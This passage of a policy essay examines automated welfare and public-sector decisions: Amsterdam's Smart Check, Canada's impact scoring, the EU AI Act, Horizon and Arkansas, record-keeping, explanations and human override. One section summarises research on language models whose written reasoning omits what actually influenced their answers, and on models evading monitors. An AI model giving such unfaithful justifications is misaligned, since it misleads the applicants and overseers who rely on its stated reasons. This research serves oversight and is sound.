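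The office learns much less from the pilot about small groups. If 500 of the applicants are self-employed, it should expect 22 or 23 wrongful refusals among them. It would have to set the limit at 33 to keep the risk of a false alarm at about 1%. If the true rate for self-employed people were 6%, the number of wrongful refusals would exceed that limit only about one time in four. The office could detect such a rate more often by including more self-employed applicants, running the pilot for longer, or accepting more false alarms. It has to rely on invented cases for circumstances that affect one household in 5,000, since there is a good chance that the pilot will not include any.

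The stopping rule should also specify which official must apply it and who decides the applications afterwards. The office needs a similar rule for restarting. Brookes (2026), in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, reported in October that Australia was about to resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties, which the government had begun suspending more than two years earlier because of an error-riddled computer system. The department said it was making the necessary changes to the software and improving training. Advocates objected that it had not shown how it had dealt with unfair and unlawful decisions. Published test results would have given both sides evidence about whether the software changes worked.

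### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model on real applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. The model, Smart Check, was a decision-support tool that flagged applications that might contain errors or fraud for an official to investigate. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in June 2025, after the city gave them several versions of the model.

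The city's developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that an official can see what raised a score. The model used 15 characteristics, including a person's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

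The developers also had to decide what fairness meant. They focused on wrongful suspicion, meaning that the model should not flag innocent people from one group more often than innocent people from another. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers then changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and the difference disappeared on the test data.

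In the pilot, bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more applications to investigators than caseworkers did, and was hardly better at finding the ones that warranted investigation. The city, which had hoped for fewer and fairer investigations, ended the project in November 2023.

People disagree about what this proves. The city's Participation Council, which represents people on welfare, had opposed the model from the start, and the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned the city that the model's basic problems could not be fixed. In their view, Amsterdam took nearly every precaution experts recommend and still could not make the model fair, so governments should not give poor people suspicion scores at all. Others credit the city for measuring the bias, stopping in time and letting outsiders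 examine the result.

The pilot supports the second view more directly. It showed that one model, trained on a few thousand cases, was not worth using, but it cannot show that every such model would fail. It also showed that a correction for bias may not work for new applicants, who can differ from the people officials investigated in the past. A pilot cannot settle De Zwart's and the council's deeper objection, which is about whether a city should treat applicants this way even if the model works. A city has to answer that question before it funds a pilot. The city still needs some way to select applications, and it should measure how often its caseworkers wrongly suspect applicants, just as it did for the model.

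### Canada's impact score

Canada prescribes precautions for its federal departments, whereas Amsterdam chose its own. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them, including software with rules written by people. Before launching a system, a department answers about a hundred questions about such things as the people affected, the data and how easily it could reverse a decision. The total score from the answers, as a share of the maximum, determines the system's impact level.

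| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects of a decision | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Reversible and brief | Software may |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | Software may |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, continuing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, permanent | A person |

The other duties increase with the level. From level II up, the department must get a review from an outside expert. A level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. At every level, departments must test for bias before launch and publish the completed assessment.

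A weakness of the scoring is that precautions can lower a system's risk level even when its decisions remain just as hard to reverse. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system that scores 54% then drops to about 46%, which moves it from level III to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Departments also answer the questions themselves, so they can influence the result.

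Evidence on compliance is thin and not encouraging. In April 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario published a register of about 300 automated tools in the federal government. By then, departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Most of the gap may be lawful, because many of the tools do not help decide anyone's case and the directive exempted systems from before April 2020. But outsiders cannot tell which omissions are lawful, because departments do not have to publish their reasons for considering a tool exempt.

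### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. Systems that evaluate whether people qualify for essential public benefits, or that reduce or reclaim those benefits, count as high-risk. The agency must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It must also set out how people will oversee the system, which Article 14 separately requires, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority.

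In Canada, the score changes what a department has to do. The European assessment sets no level of risk at which an agency must add a safeguard or abandon the system, and it does not need the authority's approval. The assessment is most useful when an agency turns its answers into a stopping rule, for example by writing down how many wrongful refusals in a named group would end the pilot.

The Act also leaves out much of the software that benefit agencies use, because its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. Husbanken's calculations probably fall outside the Act, and so would Robodebt's averaging. The Act may therefore require an assessment of a harmless learned model but not of a formula that causes harm.

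The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). An agency that launches a system before the duties apply can still do the assessment voluntarily, and data protection law may already require a similar one.

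### Who controls the design process

An assessment form records choices but does not determine who makes them. Sem Nouws (2026) argues in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, that design processes without a basis in democracy and the rule of law will produce systems that allow arbitrary use of power. Nouws adds that public servants underestimate their influence on a system as long as they do not see themselves as its designers.

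Robodebt fits this description. Lawyers knew that averaging conflicted with the statute, and the department could have known from its own website that few people would have old payslips. Different groups had access to these facts, and no one had the job of putting them together and stopping the project.

Nouws proposes a system-level designer, a public servant responsible for the whole arrangement. This person coordinates a specification that covers the software, the people who use it and the rules they work under. For the invented office, the specification would state how the program calculates income and how many minutes an official has for each proposed refusal. Nouws also wants time for reflection during design, and checks and balances on the designers, including a stronger exchange between public servants and politicians.

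Nouws evaluated these ideas in a simulated design process, which can show whether participants find them workable but not whether an agency under pressure to save money would follow them. Contact with politicians is not enough of a safeguard either. In the preface to the Robodebt report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Commissioner Catherine Holmes described how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers who wanted savings. The housing office should therefore send its specification and register of rules to parliament as well as to the minister, so that opposition members and tenants' organisations can read them before the pilot starts.

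## Keeping records and giving reasons

A signed register of rules records how a program should decide. But a household that challenges a refusal three years later needs to know what the program did with the household's file under the rules in force on the day of the refusal. In those three years, the tax agency may have corrected its figures and the supplier may have replaced the software, so the office has to save the evidence when it makes the decision.

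### What to store

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) bases its approach on English judicial review, which mostly examines how an official reached a decision. A court can check whether an official relied on an irrelevant fact without knowing how the official's mind works. Similarly, it can often check what data went into a model without understanding the mathematics. The paper divides automated decision-making into commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions, and investigating them afterwards. An agency should keep records of all four stages, starting with its reasons for buying the system.

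Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when staff do not think to record how the organisation around the software works. For example, a manual may require an official to read every proposed refusal, but only a record of each review can show whether anyone did. Practice often departs from the manual, so Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens.

In the hypothetical housing-benefit office, the record of one refusal might look like this:

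| Item | Example | What it lets someone check later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | Pay of €2,100, from the tax register on 5 April | Whether the figure was wrong |
| Version | Rules version 14, approved on 2 January | Whether the director had approved it |
| Rule applied | Income limit for three people | Which other households it affected |
| Output | Proposed refusal | Whether an official changed it |
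| Human review | E. Holm had the file open for 74 minutes and confirmed the refusal | Whether anyone examined the case |
| Notice | Exact text, posted on 14 April | Whether the household could respond |

The record for a learned model needs a few more entries, including the score and the threshold. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72, which passes because only scores of 0.75 or more trigger a review. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator has to find out whether the score or the threshold was at fault. Solozobov also distinguishes replaying a decision from judging it. An office that has kept the inputs and the program can reproduce a refusal, but this does not show that the data were adequate or that an official should have let the refusal stand.

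Good records also make a fault much cheaper to repair. Suppose the invented office's system decides every case and refuses 60,000 applications a year, and the office discovers in autumn that one income rule was wrong. Without a history of versions, staff would have to reread all 60,000 refusals, a year's work for fifty officials at 80 minutes a file. If the history shows that the faulty version ran only from January to March, about 15,000 refusals remain, or 20,000 hours of work. If each record also names the rule that led to the refusal, perhaps 4,000 remain. With the inputs stored as well, the program can recalculate those 4,000 overnight. (These figures are invented.)

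Records are useful as evidence only if nobody can change them without being detected. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that a program's log is an ordinary file, which someone with access can rewrite. An office can send its logs to a separate, restricted system. It can also number the records and include in each one a short digital fingerprint of the record before it. If anyone alters an old record, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next record. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the office should deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside body each night.

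### The Post Office's Horizon system

Britain's Post Office had detailed computer records, but the people it accused could rarely use them. In 1999 it began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from them and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data, most of which the Post Office brought itself.

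The law of evidence helped the prosecutors. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule, and courts returned to presuming that a computer had been working unless there was evidence that it had not. For subpostmasters, that evidence was in Fujitsu's error logs and detailed transaction data, which defendants seldom saw in full. Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was wrongly convicted of stealing £74,000 and went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

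In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had bugs that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in May 2024. That statute left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, on whether to change it.

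There is a case for some presumption of accuracy, since most till receipts and telephone bills are accurate and proving this at every trial would waste time. Restoring the old rule might achieve little, because a prosecutor could often satisfy it with a routine certificate. It would be more useful to require whoever relies on a system to disclose its known faults, any changes made to it and the names of those with access. A benefit statute could apply this to the housing office. If a household disputed a figure, the office would have to produce the decision record and its list of known faults, and could not rely on the figure otherwise.

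### Proving that a rule was fixed beforehand

An office may have a good reason to keep part of a rule secret, such as the score at which it starts a fraud investigation. A court then needs to know that the office did not change this threshold after seeing a particular household's file. Under the standard that Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, the office must apply the same rule to everyone and settle it before knowing whom it will affect.

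A cryptographic commitment can prove this. The office takes the file containing its rule, adds a long random number, and uses a standard formula to turn the two into a short string of characters. It publishes the string in an official gazette on 1 January. If a household goes to court in June, the office gives the judge the file and the random number, and an expert repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published string, the file has not changed, because in practice nobody can find a different file that gives the same string.

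The random number stops outsiders from guessing the secret. If the file contained only a threshold between 1 and 100, anyone could calculate the string for each value and see which one the office had published.

If the office also uses a zero-knowledge proof, it can show that it followed its rule without revealing the rule. It publishes separate commitments to the rule, a household's data and the outcome, along with a mathematical proof that applying the rule to the data gives that outcome. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule or the data. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) use such proofs to commit to and run a mechanism (a set of rules that turns participants' choices into an outcome) without disclosing it. Participants can still verify the outcome and the incentives the mechanism gives them. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a similar system for keeping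 records that prevents back-dating.

Random choices need similar protection. If the office picks households for checks at random, it could rerun the program until it got the household it wanted. Kroll and colleagues suggest generating the whole draw from one starting number that no interested party controls. For example, the office could combine a number it committed to earlier with the result of a public dice roll.

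An office can still commit to a meaningless file or lose the random number. A court can then only assume that the missing information would have counted against the office, as it may when someone destroys evidence. A commitment also doesn't show whether the rule is lawful. Robodebt's averaging formula would have passed a check against a commitment, because the program applied it consistently. A benefits office should publish its eligibility rules anyway, so commitments are worth the effort mainly for fraud thresholds and random checks.

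### Three kinds of explanation

A household whose application was refused may want to know how the system works, why it refused this application, or what would have changed the result. A general description of the system can expose an unlawful rule. Anyone who knew about Robodebt's averaging, for example, could have questioned whether the law allowed it. An explanation of the particular refusal exposes factual errors, such as a record that still lists a partner who moved out months ago. Knowing what would have changed the result helps a household judge whether correcting a fact is worth an appeal.

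European law now requires more than a general description. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked for the reasons, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had weighted certain data equally. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

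This right covers automated decisions, so it might not apply where an official genuinely decides each refusal. The duty to give reasons under ordinary administrative law may still apply. A poor notice from the invented office might read:

> Your application has been assessed under the applicable regulations. On the basis of the information available, you do not meet the eligibility criteria (code 417). This letter was generated automatically and is valid without a signature.

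The household cannot tell which condition it failed or what evidence to send. A better notice would give it something to check:

> We have refused your application of 3 March for housing benefit. Your household's income in March was €2,740, and the limit for three people is €2,600 (section 12 of the Housing Benefit Act).
>
> We counted your pay of €2,100 and Tomas Lind's pay of €640. Both figures come from the tax register. The population register lists Mr Lind at your address.
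>
> If Mr Lind did not live with you in March, your income was below the limit for two people, and you should receive €180 a month. You can show that he lived elsewhere with his new tenancy agreement, for example.
>
> A computer program compared your income with the limit. Eva Holm, an official, checked the file and made the decision. You can ask us to look again or appeal to the tribunal by 14 May. Both are free. You can call us for help. We enclose a description of how the program works.

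When a simple rule decides a case, the office can easily explain what would have reversed a refusal. With a learned model, dozens of different changes might reverse it, and the office has to choose which to mention. It should choose facts that the household can dispute or change, since nobody can act on being told they would have qualified if they were five years younger. It should also state which version of the model the explanation applies to, because the next version may treat the same change differently.

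### When nobody can explain the result

When Arkansas automated its home-care programme in January 2016, nurses still asked each person more than 280 questions. An algorithm then sorted people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours of care per week. The state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the claimants' lawyers. The director of the responsible division testified that he knew of no one at the department who could explain the algorithm. When one recipient protested the cut to her hours, the assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

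The state found in May 2016 that 47% of recipients had lost hours. Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, went from 46 hours a week to 35. At her trial that October, the algorithm's inventor found that the state's software had put her in a less severe category than it should have, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, faced a cut from 56 hours to 32. He won his administrative appeal because the state had not adequately explained the reduction, according to Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Litigation also revealed that the supplier had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020).

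In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on her claim of inadequate notice, but for the state on her claim that it lacked ascertainable standards. The state could therefore have kept the algorithm as long as it wrote better notice letters.

Another lawsuit stopped the algorithm for everyone. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, a state court found in May 2018 that the public notice of the new rule had not described the change in method, and barred the state from using the method until it adopted the rule properly. The state tried an emergency rule, and the lower court held it in contempt. The state's supreme court reversed the contempt finding, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Arkansas introduced a new system in 2019. The claimants' lawyer told The Markup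 that the new system's eligibility assessment removed about 30% of the people who had previously qualified.

Houston's school district used scores from software with secret code to decide which teachers to dismiss. The software, from the company SAS, compared the test progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS would not reveal the code even to the district, which did not check the scores. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than any teacher would. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes promptly, because correcting even one would have meant paying for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed everyone's score.

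Judge Stephen Smith's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) followed a case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had found it unfair that the controllers could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. Smith thought that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not then use the scores to dismiss teachers if the secrecy denied them due process. He rejected the claim that the scores were irrational, since the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools.

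The district settled the due process claim in October 2017, before it reached trial, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*. It agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores and to pay $237,000 towards the legal costs, according to the teachers' union AFT. In both Jacobs's case and Houston's, the judges were more willing to require that people be able to check a result than to condemn the method that produced it.

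### What an office may keep secret

Agencies have three common objections to openness: people will game the system, records will expose private lives, and suppliers will lose trade secrets.

Kroll and colleagues take seriously the risk that people will game rules that are made public. If a tax agency publishes the signs it associates with evasion, people who cheat can avoid showing them. This risk hardly applies to an eligibility rule, because a household that really lowers its income below the limit has met the condition, and the office can check this in the tax register. Gaming is easiest when an indicator is simple to change and only loosely related to what the agency wants to know. Such indicators are also likely to cast suspicion on innocent people, which is another reason to rely on them less. Even if the office keeps its fraud threshold secret, it should disclose the facts it holds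 against a household before it stops the benefit.

Privacy is a stronger objection. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed decision records could harm vulnerable people if they leaked, and that law enforcement agencies might seek access to them. They recommend storing only what a review is likely to need, restricting access and logging who views the records. Recording everything can also make the relevant facts harder to find. However, the office must keep each record for at least as long as it can reclaim the money. Otherwise it could end up demanding old payslips from households, as Robodebt did.

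Even a good notice can reveal another person's private information. The sample letter shows the applicant what Mr Lind earns, and leaving out only his pay would not hide it, because she could subtract her own from the total. The office could omit both his pay and the total, and state only that the household would be under the limit without him. She could then still argue that he had moved out, but she could not spot a mistake in his pay.

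Trade secrets are the weakest justification for secrecy. Idaho cited them when it refused to reveal the formula for its home-care budgets. A lawsuit then showed that the state had discarded most of the underlying data as flawed and gone ahead anyway, according to The Markup. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. It also held that Austria could not exclude access as a general rule. A government can avoid such disputes more simply by refusing to buy a system unless the contract lets the agency, its auditors and the courts inspect it.

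### Reasons written by a language model

Courts generally judge a public body on the reasons it acted on. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to uphold an agency's order on grounds the agency had not relied on. In the English case *Ermakov* (1995), a council told a family by letter that it would not house them because it could not confirm the harassment they described. When the family went to court, an official gave a different reason, and the Court of Appeal would not let the council substitute it. If agencies could replace their reasons later, they could decide carelessly and leave their lawyers to find a justification.

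A rule-based system can meet this standard because the record shows which rule led to the refusal. Meeting it is harder for a language model, which generates text from patterns learned from large amounts of writing. The model can write a plausible justification for almost any decision, and the justification may not describe what led to that decision.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that an explanation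 is honest.

Models can also justify contradictory answers without any planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was larger than Y, then whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes both times and gave a coherent argument for each answer. The rate of such unfaithful answers ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These rates do not carry over to the models that companies have since released to replace them, but an agency cannot assume its own model's rate is zero.

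Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to reach the answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing when they needed written reasoning to complete a task. But many benefit decisions are simple enough that a model could reach them without writing anything down, so the reasoning it supplies may have had little influence on the result.

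People also misjudge why they made a decision. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour by guessing at plausible causes. Courts still accept an official's reasons, but they can question the official, compare the reasons with the file, and reject a pretext. In 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the government's stated reason appeared contrived. A government that simply adopted a model's text as its own reasons would run a similar risk, since the text might give lawful reasons when the applicant's foreign name had changed the outcome.

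The housing office could use a language model to turn the decision record into a clear letter, as long as another program checks every figure and legal reference in the letter against the record. If a model summarises a file for an official, the office should store the summary and the model's instructions and version, and the official should write the reasons. The office can also test for hidden influences by giving the model the same file under different names. A language model's answers may vary even when the file hasn't changed, so the office would have to run each version of the file many times before attributing a difference to the name.

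## Giving people the power to override the system

A stored record may show an official that a refusal is wrong, but this helps the household only if the official can change the result. An override is a person's power to replace the system's outcome in an individual case. In November 2025 Australia took this power away from the people who assess how much home care older citizens need, and a year later its parliament was still debating whether to restore it.

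### Four arrangements

An agency can have an official approve every case before a letter goes out, or only those the software flags as doubtful. It can also let the system decide alone and have an official replace the result when a household or a colleague asks. Alongside any of these arrangements, it is worth giving someone the power to stop the whole system.

| Arrangement | Authority | Time | Information | Protection from blame |
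|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | To reject any proposal without a superior's consent | Enough for every file | The whole file, including the evidence behind the proposal | No targets for speed or for agreeing with the system |
| Review of flagged cases | To decide the case afresh | Enough for doubtful files, which take longest | Why the software flagged the case | No penalty for slow files |
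| Override on request | To replace the result, even after the letter has gone out | Enough for a few long cases | The household's account and the rule that decided the case | Written reasons that count in the official's favour |
| Power to stop the system | To suspend it at once | Staff ready to take over | Error figures across all cases | No penalty for a false alarm |

Authority is the easiest of these to grant on paper. The ten officials at the hypothetical housing-benefit office had formal authority over 60,000 proposed refusals, but had time to use it on only a fifth of them.

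Agencies need to plan for how officials will be blamed for mistakes as carefully as they plan for the time officials need. If an official wrongly overrides the system, the mistake is recorded as hers. If she accepts a wrong output, her manager will probably blame the software. Accepting is therefore safer for her, even when overriding would be better for the household. An agency can reduce this incentive by rechecking some accepted cases as well as the overridden ones, and by treating an override with honest written reasons as proper conduct even if someone later reverses it.

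Australia's health department forbade aged-care assessors to correct an algorithm's results and then held them responsible for wrong ones, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. It is fair to hold assessors responsible for the information they enter, but not for the result a formula calculates from it.

An override on request reaches only people who know that something is wrong and ask. It suits unusual circumstances that the household can describe, and does little about a misread rule that nobody outside the office can see. (An AI agent that acts in many steps needs further controls, since it may do harm before there is any result to check.)

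### When review reduces errors

Reviewers correct some of a system's errors, but they also change some correct decisions into wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *f* the share of correct decisions that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

The left side counts correct overrides and the right side counts incorrect ones, so the condition requires more than half of all overrides to be correct. An agency can check this by having someone else decide a sample of the overridden cases.

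The invented office's system gets 5% of its 200,000 decisions wrong, which is 10,000 errors. Suppose that officials reviewing the files catch 60% of the errors but wrongly change 5% of the correct decisions. If they review every file, they correct 6,000 errors and create 9,500 new ones, so the total rises to 13,500. If the software can pick out 20,000 doubtful files, of which 6,000 are wrong, and officials review only those, they correct 3,600 errors and create 700. The total then falls to 7,100. All these figures are invented.

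| Files reviewed | Share wrong before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Total errors afterwards | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| All 200,000 | 5% | 6,000 | 9,500 | 13,500 | 50,000 |
| The 140,000 grants | 0.7% | 600 | 6,950 | 16,350 | 35,000 |
| The 60,000 refusals | 15% | 5,400 | 2,550 | 7,150 | 15,000 |
| 20,000 flagged files | 30% | 3,600 | 700 | 7,100 | 5,000 |

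If each official works 1,600 hours a year, reviewing every file would take about 31 officials, and reviewing only the flagged files would take about three. Rearranging the condition gives a break-even error rate of *f* / (*d* + *f*), which is 7.7% here. Officials should not review any group of files in which the system's error rate is lower than that.

Reviewing all refusals leaves about as many errors as reviewing only the flagged files, but fewer of them are wrongful refusals. Suppose every flagged file is a proposed refusal. Reviewing only the flagged files leaves 5,400 wrongful refusals and 1,700 wrongful grants, while reviewing all refusals leaves 3,600 and 3,550. Anyone who considers a wrongful refusal clearly worse than a wrongful grant should prefer to review all refusals, if the office can spare another 10,000 hours. Counting a wrongful refusal as three wrongful grants lowers the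 break-even error rate for reviewing refusals from 7.7% to 2.7%.

A full examination takes 80 minutes, compared with 15 for a short check. If full examinations of the flagged files caught 90% of the errors and wrongly changed only 3% of the correct decisions, the total number of errors would fall to 5,020, but the work would take about 26,700 hours. The short checks prevent one error for every 1.7 hours of work, whereas preventing each additional error through full examinations would take more than ten hours.

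Deference makes review less effective, but review can still reduce errors. If officials accept half of the proposals without looking, *d* and *f* both fall by half and the break-even rate stays the same. Reviewing the flagged files then reduces errors to 8,550 instead of 7,100. Whether review reduces or adds errors depends on *d* / *f*, which is how many times more likely officials are to override a wrong decision than a correct one. At this office, the ratio must be above 19 for reviewing every file to reduce errors, but only above 2.3 for reviewing the flagged files. These officials have a ratio of 12 on the flagged files.

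That ratio may be lower for flagged files, because cases that are hard for the software are often hard for people too. If officials caught only 40% of the errors in these files and wrongly reversed 20% of the correct decisions, the total would rise to 10,400. The office can measure both rates by mixing files with known answers into the officials' ordinary work.

### How well people catch a system's errors

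Researchers first identified automation bias in cockpit crews, as *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) recounts. The bias can undermine any policy that relies on an official to catch an automated system's mistakes.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He compared what they require of people with existing research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He also thought that the policies make matters worse by making faulty systems appear safe. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and submit it to public review before adopting the system. His study did not test any of the 41 policies in operation, so it is better support for requiring such evidence than for concluding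 that oversight always fails.

Experiments disagree about how readily people defer to automated systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% and 20% correctly. If we use these figures as estimates of *d* and *f*, even the very experienced radiologists would improve on a system only if it was wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

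Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) found no automation bias in three Dutch experiments about teachers' contracts. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the last group were civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. This can be consistent with the mammography result, because people may follow both kinds of advice too readily. The Dutch experiments measured whether people defer more to a machine than to a human expert, while Dratsch and colleagues measured how much wrong advice worsens people's judgments.

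The second Dutch experiment did find selective adherence, meaning that people followed advice more when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. It made no difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made the civil servants more alert. If so, this alertness may fade as officials forget the scandal.

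Officials have also resisted faulty scores in real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners use a risk score to help decide which calls to a child-abuse hotline to investigate. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners could compare the score with the caller's account and the county's records.

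Outside information seems to matter for judges too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and there were signs that they made better use of relevant information it lacked. Some judges should therefore keep the power to override and others probably should not, a difference that an average across all judges would hide.

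Reviewers can't detect some faults from a single case, however well they know that case. In an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Each participant saw one recommendation at a time, so an agency has to look for discrimination in its results across many cases.

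The value of an override also depends on how good the system is. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk assessment in some bail cases and not in others. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but following it alone would generally have been worse than leaving the judge in charge. In the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, the model substantially outperformed judges, though the two studies used different models, courts and methods.

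Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than people alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. This fits the calculation for the housing office, where officials improve the result only in the files that the system handles poorly.

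An office can also have officials write down their own answer before they see the system's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs of this kind with 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so managers should expect complaints. For the housing office, letting officials telephone the household is probably more valuable, because it gives them facts that the software never had.

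### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, the agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, two people must normally confirm the match separately.

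These duties will not cover benefit systems until December 2027. Even then, the Act sets no minimum review time per case and does not require an agency to show that its overseers catch more errors than they cause. The housing office could train its staff, give them full authority, and still comply with Article 14 even if their reviews raised errors from 10,000 to 13,500. Requiring agencies to provide that evidence, as Green demands, would fill this gap.

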